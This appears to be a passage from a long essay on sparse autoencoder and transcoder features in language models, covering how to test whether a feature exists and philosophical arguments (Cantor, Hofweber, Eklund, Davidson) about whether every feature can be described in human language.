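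*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that two runs can also learn matching directions but differ in when those directions are active. A strict comparison should check both. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as shared only if its dictionary direction and the weights that activate it both match those of the same feature in the other run, each with a cosine above 0.7.

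Finding the same feature in every training run would not establish what it means. All the runs use the same network, and usually the same texts and training objective, so they can all produce the same error. In Ma, Liang and colleagues' simplified model, for example, the autoencoder would keep the cue "wait" and lose most of the reasoning, whatever its random starting point. Each dictionary would then contain nearly the same direction, and labeling that direction "reasoning" would be wrong every time.

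### Predicting the effect on the output

Neither fresh text nor a second dictionary tells the auditor whether the component affects what the network does next. To find out, she has to edit an activation during a run. If she changes one feature and passes on only the autoencoder's edited reconstruction, she also deletes the error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to capture. With a dictionary that explains 85% of the variation in the activations, she loses the other 15%, and this alone could change the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the error. When feature i changes from strength z to z′, the activation h becomes

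h′ = h + (z′ − z)dᵢ

Without naming the component, the auditor can apply this edit to 100 prompts, record the average change in the score of each possible next token, and check whether the changes are the same on another 100 prompts.

Almost any direction has some predictable effect. Near the end of the network, Liu and Deng's output score roughly predicts what adding a direction will do, even for a random direction. The auditor should therefore compare her edit with edits of the same size in other directions, and check that the tokens she expected to stay the same did. She should also use a replacement strength that occurs naturally, because an extreme value can put the network in a state that no text would produce.

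An effect that passes these controls shows that the network responds when a researcher intervenes on the direction. To test whether the direction also matters in ordinary runs, the researcher can remove the component along it on texts where it is active. A negative result is hard to interpret because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, a second pathway may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

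### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The strongest test is to choose a specific change in behavior in advance and then try to produce it. In the best-known example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

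To look for the intermediate step, Lindsey and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate the computation of the network's neurons instead of copying an activation. Theirs had 30 million features. They combined it with the original model's attention patterns and correction terms for the transcoder's errors to form a replacement model whose steps they could trace. They drew a graph of which features increased or decreased which others on this prompt, removed the minor ones, and grouped the rest by hand under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Texas" group of features is what people call "the Texas feature" in this experiment.

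In the graph, the Dallas group activated the Texas group, and the Texas and capital groups together led to "Austin". The graph also showed a direct shortcut from Dallas to "Austin", so both explanations were partly right.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed Texas. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

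They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a California group where the Texas group had been. Back in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

The researchers fixed the labels and groups before measuring the interventions' effects, so they could not adjust a label to fit the answer. The specific answer is also much better evidence than an arbitrary change would be, because general damage to the network might well stop it from producing "Austin" but would be very unlikely to make it produce "Sacramento".

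The strength of the edit was less constrained. Some other swaps needed a stronger edit before the answer changed, mostly when the new features stood for something other than a US state. Raising the strength until the answer changes gives a tester extra chances to succeed. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their published examples from their successes, and they estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment shows that such a step exists in one computation, but it doesn't measure how often a search for one will succeed.

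### The Dallas test without names

Most of the experiment would work without the name "Texas". The name helped with three steps, and something else could replace it in each.

| Step | What the name contributed | Version without a name |
|---|---|---|
| Find features that affect the answer | Nothing | Unchanged |
| Group them | People put Texas-related features together | Group features that are active on the same tokens and promote the same outputs |
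| Choose a second prompt | People chose a city in another state | Replace one word at random until a different group is active |
| Predict the answer | People knew the capital of California | Use the model's own answer to the second prompt |
| Edit and measure | Nothing | Unchanged |

The weakness of this substitute for the prediction is that copying the *entire* activation from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt would probably also produce "Sacramento", and the auditor would learn nothing about her chosen group. She can avoid this by adding a second question. Suppose the model completes "the largest city in the state containing Dallas is" with "Houston" and the Oakland version with "Los Angeles". She takes the strengths of the second group from the Oakland *capital* prompt and inserts them into the Dallas *largest-city* prompt, where she suppresses the first group. The prediction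 is "Los Angeles". Neither prompt produces that answer on its own, and copying everything across should give "Sacramento". She gets the prediction by running the unedited model on the Oakland largest-city prompt, so she never needs to know that the groups concern states.

Her written prediction could then read: "In layer 14, setting features 1204 and 9877 to zero and giving features 3310 and 15062 the strengths they have on prompt q will raise the log-odds of the predicted token against the original answer by at least 5 on at least 40 of 50 new prompts. Of 100 swaps of the same size between other features, at most five will do as well." The log-odds are log(p(predicted)/p(original)). If the model gives the original answer a probability of 80% and the predicted token 1%, the log-odds must rise by more than log 80, or about 4.4, for the predicted token to become the more likely of the two.

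Pierucci and colleagues propose similar criteria for representations that nobody can interpret. They look for structures that recur across prompts and datasets, that different methods can recover, and that have more specific effects than equally large disruptions. They add that people's labels for the structure should vary while its measured behavior stays the same, which helps show that the feature is hard to describe but not that it exists.

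The name "Texas" lets an auditor predict how the model will answer questions that nobody has yet asked it, such as who governs the state or which states border it. Without the name, the auditor can predict only combinations of behavior that they have already observed. The nameless test also doesn't show that the group means "Texas", because a group that stood for "the legal system that applies in Dallas" might pass it too.

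### What random networks and random dictionaries achieve

A test supports the claim that a feature exists only if it would usually fail when there is no such feature. Researchers have checked whether tests meet this condition by putting randomness into the network or the dictionary.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on ordinary and randomised versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they used the trained version, the version before any training, and two versions in which they replaced trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these replaced all the weights, and the other kept the trained vectors for reading and scoring tokens. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time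 a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent input.

They then had a language model describe 100 features per autoencoder and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower. Heap and colleagues suggest that language itself may already be a sum of sparse features, such as individual words, which a random network passes on largely intact. If so, these features would probably also appear in new text and recur across dictionaries, although Heap and colleagues did not test recurrence.

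An auditor can measure a difference between the features of trained and randomised models without describing them. For each feature, let pₜ be the share of its total activity that falls on token t in the texts that activate it most. The entropy −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ is 0 if the feature responds to a single token, and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight tokens. In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised models it stayed low, which suggests that their features mostly tracked one or a few tokens. High entropy alone does not prove that a model has learned a feature, because the control with random inputs also had high entropy throughout.

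Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the network unchanged. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 directions. In the "frozen decoder" version, the dictionary directions kept their random starting values throughout training. In the "frozen encoder" version, the weights that determine what activates each feature kept theirs. In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, each dictionary direction could change, but its cosine with its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above.

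The RAVEL benchmark tests the causal effects of features. In the sentence "Paris is in France", a tester replaces the strengths of some features on "Paris" with their strengths on "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as that people in Paris speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

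| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Description score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a given concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they look. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to the start, so the soft-frozen dictionary had plenty of room to learn. The completely frozen decoder scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained version at comparable settings. The frozen decoder would also fail the recurrence test, because two independent sets of random directions match only by chance.

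RAVEL also gives the tester a lot of freedom, because a training process selects which of the tens of thousands of features to transfer so that the edit succeeds. With that many directions, even random ones can combine to produce almost any change. The results therefore undermine the claim that a successful edit shows the dictionary has found the network's own features. They are weaker evidence against a test in which someone chooses one or a few features beforehand and gets the answer they predicted.

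Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so they could compare each learned dictionary with the true features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder types recovered only 7–9% of the 3,200, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Failing to find a feature in a dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks it, particularly if the feature is rare.

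### When the mapping is too flexible

The freedom to choose the edit is a more general problem. Researchers often want to show that a network implements a certain algorithm, such as "find the state, then find its capital". The theory of *causal abstraction* defines what this means. If we replace the algorithm's intermediate value (the state) with its value from another input, the algorithm gives a new answer. The network implements the algorithm if a corresponding replacement inside it always gives the same answer as the algorithm.

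Somebody has to say which replacement corresponds. A tester chooses an invertible *alignment map* φ, which rewrites the activation in new coordinates, and assigns some of these coordinates to the intermediate value. She then computes

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the assigned coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

and lets the network continue from h′. The share of swaps that give the algorithm's answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. In a method called distributed alignment search, a training process adjusts φ to make this accuracy as high as possible.

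Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test can be far too easy to pass. If φ may be any invertible function, then for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some φ gives perfect accuracy on swaps between inputs. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible output can be reached from some activation in each layer.

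The proof relies on every input producing a distinct activation. A sufficiently complicated φ can therefore identify the input from its activation and output the intermediate values the algorithm would have had. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can map the new values to an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map computes all the algorithm's steps, so the network only has to be capable of producing the outputs.

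This also happens in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm's only intermediate value was the order of the names. With complex non-linear maps, they reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

Causal tests also leave other ambiguities. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several algorithms fitted the same network, and a single algorithm fitted different parts of it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions, but this agreement doesn't establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is located. To locate them, a researcher has to divide the network's variables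 into separate blocks and assign one block to each variable of the algorithm.

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. For the sentences with names, Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex maps had near-perfect accuracy from the start. But researchers disagree about whether networks store everything linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but reports no known example of a causal variable represented non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. A linear test might miss such a variable if one existed.

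Linear maps can also find things that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical English language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A direction elsewhere in the model determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

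Suppose the extra neuron is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and the number coordinate is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" then gives (−3, −1), and the version with "woman" gives (3, −1). A tester who swaps each coordinate separately finds that gender has no effect on the verb. But suppose her map has an axis halfway between the two coordinates, v = (1, 1)/√2, and she swaps the component along v:

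h′ = (−3, −1) + [(6, 0) · v]v = (−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)

The edit makes the number coordinate clearly plural, and the model continues with "are". This happens because the edit carried a signal from a place the model never uses to one it does. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the model has a feature that makes verbs plural after feminine subjects.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. They also found such features in real language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an older example that works similarly but routes the signal through a normally dormant pathway. In the parasite case, the network uses the second direction in ordinary runs, but for something else.

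### Restrictions that give an existence claim content

An existence claim is informative only if the permitted edits could easily have failed. One way to measure a tester's freedom is to count her choices. A rotation of the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations has about 2.65 million adjustable numbers. Choosing one feature from a dictionary of 73,728 takes only about 16 yes-or-no decisions, while choosing a subset of any size takes 73,728. A successful edit is weak evidence if the rotation or subset was trained to produce the desired outcome. It is much stronger evidence if the tester picked a single feature from a dictionary whose training never involved that outcome.

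Testing on new material further limits the tester's freedom. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained their non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, and accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to read the network. A random split of the same kinds of examples would not have revealed this, so the auditor should hold out whole categories of words or topics.

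The researcher should also run the entire procedure, including the search for a map or feature, on a randomised copy of the network. A successful swap supports the existence claim only if the procedure does much worse on the copy. Comparing only the final edit is too weak a test, because most false positives would come from the search.

To catch parasites, she can compare the algorithm with unedited runs. The imaginary model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter", which contradicts the supposed rule. She can also separately change the part of the edit that detects something and the part that influences the output. In the example, setting the extra neuron to its opposite value changes nothing, so the network cannot be using it. In a real network these parts may be hard to separate, and each may have weak effects. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore regard a successful intervention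 as necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful to the network.

A claim that a feature exists might read: "Feature 3310 of this dictionary, which we chose before the test, changes this network's output in the predicted way on topics we did not use to find it. Removing it from ordinary runs also has the predicted effect, and the same procedure fails on a randomised copy of the network." Each part could turn out false, and none depends on a description of the feature.

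### Whether features belong to the network or to the tool

A sceptic could accept all these results and still object that the features are products of the dictionary. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, and their contents vary with the random start, the dictionary size and the penalty on activity. On this view, "feature 3310" is a fact about one training run of an autoencoder, not about the network being studied.

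The objection applies to the Dallas experiment too. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the Texas features are parts of the transcoder, and that the graph explains the original model only if the transcoder imitates it faithfully. Researchers judge this largely by comparing outputs, but two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise distinguish *behavioral* faithfulness, where an explanation gives the right outputs, from *explanatory* faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer.

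The main reply, which Šekrst and Geld accept in part, is that the effects come from the original model. The transcoder supplied the directions for the edit, but Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the answer "Sacramento". If those directions had been unrelated to the original model's computation, there would have been little reason to expect it to give the predicted answer. This kind of test can therefore reveal errors in a dictionary.

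Some effects of editing a feature are stronger evidence for the graph than others. The editing method of Lindsey and colleagues holds the earlier layers at values set by the edit, so some effects on other features are bound to match the graph. Effects on later features can differ from it, and some of the graph's indirect connections may not exist in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the final output as their most important evidence.

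Song and colleagues consider a milder version of the objection, that features are a useful way of dividing up activations but need not be the network's own units. They reply that a stable division is more useful, and that good training choices can make the division considerably more stable. This is a good reason to measure consistency, but it doesn't refute the objection, because a stable method can divide activations in the same wrong places every time.

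Suppose a network has separate directions for "cat" and "car", and a dictionary contains only their sum. The sum may recur in every training run. Adding it to an activation will predictably promote words about both cats and cars, and removing it will suppress them. An auditor could correctly conclude that the network responds to this direction and that its parts affect the output, but she would be wrong to treat it as one unit. To discover this, she would have to split the direction and show that the pieces have separate effects. No series of such tests can prove that a direction has no further parts, so she can defend the claim that a direction with certain effects exists, but must leave open whether the network's own computation uses it as one unit.

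## Whether every feature could be described in human language

Suppose the auditor's component passes the tests for existence, and several people then spend months trying and failing to describe it. She may begin to suspect that it can't be described. In September 2026, Pierucci and colleagues set out a short mathematical argument that seems to support her. It proves that some properties of a network's internal states have no description.

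### More properties than descriptions

The argument concerns one place in the network, such as the output of a certain layer. A state z is the list of numbers at that place, and Z is the set of all possible states. A property divides the states into those that have it and those that don't, so we can treat any subset of Z as a property. For example, "the refusal-related feature is active" corresponds to the subset of states in which that feature is active. The set of all properties is the set of all subsets of Z, written P(Z).

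A description is a finite string of symbols, which may include mathematical notation and computer code as well as ordinary words. We can list all possible strings in order of length, starting with the one-symbol strings. Every string has a place in this list, so the set of strings is *countable*. Many strings are nonsense or describe the same property as another string, so the set of properties that have a description is also at most countable.

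Pierucci and colleagues next idealise the network by treating Z as infinite, as it would be if each number in a state could have infinitely many decimal places. By Cantor's theorem, every set has more subsets than members, so no list can contain all the subsets of an infinite Z, and some properties therefore have no description.

Cantor's proof also shows how to construct a property that the list leaves out. Let D₁, D₂, D₃, … be the described properties, and let z₁, z₂, z₃, … be distinct states. The new property includes each state zₙ exactly when Dₙ excludes it, so it differs from every property on the list.

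| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | **in** | out | in |
| D₂ | in | **in** | out |
| D₃ | out | out | **out** |
| New property | out | out | in |

The new property differs from every property on the list in at least one state, so it cannot be on the list.

We could describe the new property in a few sentences, even though no string on the list describes it, because our sentences rely on the rule that matches each string to the property it describes. The language can't express that rule. If it could, our sentences would be one of the strings on the list, say number k, and the new property would include z_k exactly when it excludes z_k, which is impossible. A richer language could express the rule and describe the new property, but there would be other properties it couldn't describe.

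The argument therefore proves that every language is unable to express some properties, but not the stronger claim that some property can't be expressed in any language. For any single property, we can imagine a language with a word for it. People also extend their languages, for example by agreeing that a new word means whatever a certain machine picks out. To call a feature undescribable, the auditor has to say which language she means and what additions she would allow.

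### The same count for a real network

A real network stores each number with limited precision, so Z is finite. If an activation consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, there are 2^65,536 possible states, or about 10^19,728. N states have 2^N properties, and we could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say that the gap becomes one of complexity, because most of the lists would be far too long for anyone to use.

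With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^470 possible 100-word texts, including meaningless ones. There are vastly more states than that, and vastly more properties than states. The chance that some 100-word text exactly describes a randomly chosen property is therefore practically zero.

But a trained network has room for very few of these properties. Suppose a dictionary lists 34 million candidate features. About 25 bits are enough to give each feature its own number, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word texts, more than enough to give each feature its own text. Most of these pairings would be useless. If we assigned "turnip cathedral" to feature 3310, nobody would learn anything about the feature from it. Having enough texts for every feature therefore doesn't show that any of them conveys what the feature responds to.

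Counting also doesn't show that some features are indescribable when a description is tested in the ordinary way, on a limited set of passages. Across 200 passages, a feature can be active or inactive in 2^200 patterns, or about 10^60. There are far more 100-word texts than that, so the count gives no reason to think that any pattern lacks a description. A description also doesn't have to be exact to be useful.

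More basically, the argument can't show that a feature in a dictionary is undescribable, because every feature in every dictionary already has a description by the argument's own standard. The autoencoder's rule for when a feature is active consists of only 4,096 weights and a constant. At 16 bits each, these take up about 8 kilobytes, as much information as 4,200 words from our vocabulary. This rule is a finite description in the argument's sense, since Pierucci and colleagues give "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold t" as an example of one.

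Much else in the network also has a finite description. The network's weights and the rules for running it form a finite text, though a very long one. So for any output we can specify, "the states from which this network produces that output" is a finite description too. Cantor's theorem implies that some properties have no finite description, but the auditor could not find a network using one of those properties in this way.

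Pierucci and colleagues call it an empirical question whether the properties that a trained model uses lie outside human concepts. Their argument establishes that a property can exist without a description in human language, but it gives the auditor no reason to think that her component lacks one.

A computer can use eight kilobytes of weights to determine exactly when a component is active, but the weights don't show a person what a recipe, a court judgment and a football report that activate it have in common. The mathematical argument that every feature can be described counts the weights as a description because they designate the feature exactly. It doesn't show that every feature can be described in a way a person would understand.

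### Whether "some property has no description" can be true

The claim that some property has no description is ambiguous, because "some" has two readings. On the *objectual* reading, "some grain of sand has no name" is true if there is a grain of sand without a name, whether or not anyone can say which. On the *substitutional* reading, it is true only if replacing "some grain of sand" with an expression from our own language gives a true sentence. Any name we put in makes "… has no name" false, so on this reading the original sentence is false too, even if nearly every grain of sand is nameless.

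The choice between the two readings hardly matters for the features in a dictionary. Each has an index, so if "feature 3310 has no adequate English description" is true, then "some feature has no adequate English description" is true on both readings.

Suppose the auditor says that feature 3310 stands for some property that no English predicate expresses. (A predicate is an expression, such as "is sarcastic", that we apply to a thing to say something about it.) On the objectual reading, this could be true if properties exist whether or not anyone has words for them. On the substitutional reading, she must be able to complete the sentence with a predicate, as in "feature 3310 stands for being sarcastic, and no English predicate expresses being sarcastic". Any such sentence refutes itself. So on this reading she could truly say that a vehicle has no description, but never that it has a content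 that English can't express.

In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, the philosopher Hofweber asks the corresponding question about facts: are there any that human beings cannot state or even think? Facts that are merely too long to state don't count. For example, nobody could ever state the distance between every pair of the roughly 10^24 grains of sand on earth, but each part of that fact is easy to state. Hofweber calls such facts *de facto* ineffable, and reserves *completely* ineffable for those we couldn't state or think even with unlimited time and memory.

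If facts exist independently of us, we have good reasons to expect some of the second kind. Human minds evolved to deal with medium-sized objects that people needed to eat or avoid, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they could represent everything else as well. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but not that Greece has an economic crisis, and we can easily imagine creatures able to represent facts that are similarly beyond us. Hofweber also gives a counting argument much like the one about network states. For every real number r there is the fact that r is a real number, so there are more facts than sentences.

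To find out what our minds might be missing, Hofweber imagines an alien who speaks our language perfectly and tries to tell us a fact we cannot express. If we lacked a way to refer to some object, the alien could give us its name. If we lacked a word for a property, the alien might give us one, though we might then use it without understanding it. The problem is more serious if we lack a sentence structure. "The glass broke because it fell" does more than ascribe a property to an object, and we can say it only because our language has the connective "because". There might be other connectives, or different ways of building a sentence, that no human mind can use, and the alien could not supply these by giving us a new name.

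By this standard, a single strange feature in a dictionary is a mild case, because the auditor already has a name for it but doesn't understand it.

Hofweber also asks why we never seem to run into anything inexpressible, such as an object that we can see but that none of our concepts fit. One explanation is that our concepts lead only to one another, much as adding, subtracting and multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number. A creature that knew only whole numbers and these three operations would never come across one half, although fractions lie between all the numbers it knows. On this hypothesis, inexpressible things would be all around us but well hidden. A feature that anyone could locate and switch on and off, but that no one could ever describe, would be an exception. This is perhaps a weak reason to suspect that the auditor's component can be described but hasn't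 been yet.

All this assumes that "some fact" has the objectual reading, an assumption Hofweber ends up rejecting for facts. "I need an assistant" implies "I need something", even if there is no particular person I need. "My daughter wants a unicorn" implies "she wants something", although there are no unicorns. In such sentences, "something" seems to work more like a very long "or" statement than like a pick from a collection of existing things. "She wants something" then means that she wants a unicorn, or a bicycle, or a day off, and so on through everything our language allows us to put there. If talk about facts works the same way, "we can express every fact" is a very long "and" statement whose parts are all sentences of our language. We can express each of them, so the whole statement is true.

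The full theory also lets variables stand for objects that have no names, which answers the counting argument. For example, in the English sentence form "x is a real number", x may stand for any real number, including the nameless ones. Hofweber's *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions* gives the details.

Hofweber distinguishes this reasoning from cheating, as when a man "proves" that he owns everything by declaring that "everything" covers only his possessions. The man restricts the word to part of what it normally covers, whereas on the theory just described there is no larger collection of facts for the word to leave out. Whether the theory is correct depends on how people use words such as "something" and "that", which Hofweber regards as a largely empirical question about language. The matter isn't settled, and Schindler's *Deflationary Theories of Properties and Their Ontology*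 (2021) poses a problem for the way Hofweber's theory deals with inexpressible properties.

Even if the theory is right, it helps the auditor little. It implies only that a speaker with unlimited time and memory could describe her component in a sentence. The component would count as expressible even if that sentence were a trillion words long.

### Strange predicates, strange grammar and content that is never true or false

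An AI system's content could be foreign to us for many different reasons. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) describes three imagined cases. In the first, people in a town have begun to die younger, and an AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and other data for the cause. It finds a crucial factor and points to some examples, which include a few hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. No word or phrase in our language covers exactly these things. In the second, a system that makes maps keeps improving its methods until people can no longer recognise the results as maps. In the third, a language model produces sentences that look like English but really express something like constraints on probabilities, with no conditions under which they would be true.

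Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, points out that these cases differ in kind, and sorts them as follows.

| What is unfamiliar | Example |
|---|---|
| A predicate | The factor behind the early deaths |
| The logical categories from which sentences are built | A language without names or predicates |
| The kind of content a whole sentence has | Sentences that constrain probabilities and have no truth conditions |

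The standard example of a strange predicate is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue". Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. The definition is short and clear, but the property seems artificial because it joins two unrelated conditions. Speakers whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen", which swaps green and blue in the definition, could say the same about green. For them, a thing is green if it is grue and someone observes it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody does. How complicated a property looks therefore depends partly on the words one starts with.

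Eklund thinks it fairly obvious that there could be languages with predicates like "grue", including predicates so strange that we would struggle to learn them. But they would still be predicates, and a language that differed from ours only in this way would have a familiar structure. Cappelen and Dever likewise call this shared category a place to start. We know the system sorts things by whether they have the factor, so we could perhaps learn the factor from examples, or find a category of our own that comes close.

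A feature from a sparse autoencoder would belong with the strange predicates. The autoencoder gives each feature one number at each position in a text. If we ask only whether the number is above zero, the feature sorts positions into two groups, as a predicate does. If we also use the number's size, the feature works like "tall" or "warm", which apply by degree. The auditor's component might be active on recipes in the first 500 tokens of a document and on court judgments after that. This pattern would be as artificial as "grue", and as easy to state once somebody had thought of it.

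Several of the imaginary features in the paper by Pierucci and colleagues are of this sort. One, which they call an "Echoid", makes distant words more likely to share a certain letter, and they say that people could describe it completely. A harder example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "An expectation that turns out to be wrong" covers all four, but Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the model might be tracking something more specific. The auditor could test this by looking for wrong expectations that leave the feature inactive. Finding some would show that the phrase is too broad, but not that a better one is impossible.

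Dictionary features look like predicates because the tool gives every feature that form, however the network itself works. So the auditor can't conclude that the network contains nothing stranger than predicates. Eklund discusses a language, devised by the philosopher Agustín Rayo, in which every sentence is a string of symbols of a single type. Each string corresponds to a set of ways the world could be, but no symbol in it names a thing or ascribes a property. The symbols work more like coordinates on a map. An activation is also a list of items of a single type, so it resembles a sentence of Rayo's language more than a sentence of English. Perhaps an autoencoder translates something like coordinates into something like predicates and loses some of the content.

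An unusual form can hide familiar content. Eklund considers the string "mortal senile wise", which consists only of predicates and isn't an English sentence. We could easily agree that it means "something is mortal, senile and wise", and it would no longer seem strange. In a similar example cited by Pierucci and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use the circle for calculations. No single direction captures this, but "the days of the week, in order, with Monday after Sunday" describes it well.

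Content without truth conditions may already be familiar from ordinary language. "Ouch" expresses pain, and it is neither true nor false. Cappelen and Dever use it to show how people could communicate with something whose content has no truth conditions, through what they call *bridging*. "I am in pain" doesn't mean the same as "ouch", because it is a report that can be true or false, but anyone who hears "ouch" can treat it as that report and understand most of what matters. Suppose a feature doesn't track anything in the text and only makes the next words more formal. It can't be wrong about anything, so it fails Harding's test of misrepresentation, but "this feature makes the next words more formal" is still a good output-side description of it.

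Eklund believes that languages with a truly alien structure are possible. He says he bases this on the question "why not?" and on rejecting the arguments against such languages, not on the examples, which might all turn out to have a familiar structure. This is a reasonable view about what is possible, but it isn't evidence that today's networks contain such structures.

### Davidson's argument against untranslatable languages

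The best-known argument against alien content is in the philosopher Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Davidson rejects the idea that different people or cultures might think in systems of concepts that can't be compared. He treats a conceptual scheme as a language, or a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another. Two people would then have different schemes only if neither could translate the other's language. Nobody can set aside their own language and still think, so there is no neutral position from which to compare the two schemes.

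Davidson finds one very quick argument that every language can be translated unsatisfactory. Suppose we meet creatures who make complicated noises, and we fail to translate any of them. Any evidence that translation is impossible seems to be equally good evidence that the noises aren't a language. Davidson objects that this simply makes translatability part of the definition of a language, when it ought to be the conclusion of an argument.

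The longer version begins with how we find out what a speaker means. If a stranger says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, we can guess that the word means "rabbit", but only by assuming that the stranger believes a rabbit is there. We could work out the stranger's meanings from their beliefs, or their beliefs from their meanings, but at first we know neither. We can only start by assuming that the stranger is right about most things, by our own standards. By the time we can attribute any beliefs to the stranger, we have already translated much of what they say.

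Davidson argues that we can't make sense of an alien language consisting mostly of true sentences that we can't translate, because we don't understand "true", as applied to sentences, independently of translation. For example, we explain what it is for the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" to be true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, which also translates it. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the result, we could never be entitled to conclude that other people's concepts or beliefs differ radically from ours.

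When translation fails only in part, we can make sense of the failure because there is enough agreement elsewhere. If a stranger applies a word to all rabbits and a few hares, we can say either that the word expresses a concept slightly different from ours, or that it means "rabbit" and the stranger has made some mistakes. Davidson thinks that no evidence could force us to choose the first description.

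Hofweber reaches a similar conclusion from how we use "every fact", not from a theory of what makes translation possible. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to reject it for AI. First, we might try Davidson's method and get no translation. We could see that an alien was acting intelligently and sorting objects into categories, and still find that none of our categories matched its own. Second, and more important in their view, the method might not apply at all, because it involves looking for beliefs, desires, rational action or knowledge, and an AI system might have contents but none of these.

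The first reply is strong for single categories. We can observe that a system puts the same objects in the same pile every time, even if we have no word for the pile. But a follower of Davidson could accept this, because if we can see which objects go in the pile, we have begun to learn the category and may only need to add a word for it to our language.

The second reply removes an obstacle to alien content, but if a system has no beliefs and never acts for reasons, there is less reason to think that its states have any content. Cappelen and Dever illustrate the problem with someone who insists that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, and that the position of its quartz crystals gives it this meaning. Adding that rocks have their own way of meaning things doesn't justify the claim. Anyone who claims that a system has alien content has to explain why its states count as having content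 at all. For AI, part of the explanation might be that people build these systems to serve human purposes. Cappelen and Dever suggest that something like Davidson's method may be possible on that basis.

The auditor can still claim that her component exists. A component is not a language, and she can show that the network uses it without deciding whether it means anything. But Davidson's argument casts doubt on the further claim that the component has a meaning no human could express. So far, she has shown that the component is active on certain texts and that removing it changes the output. This evidence is equally consistent with the component having no meaning in any demanding sense.

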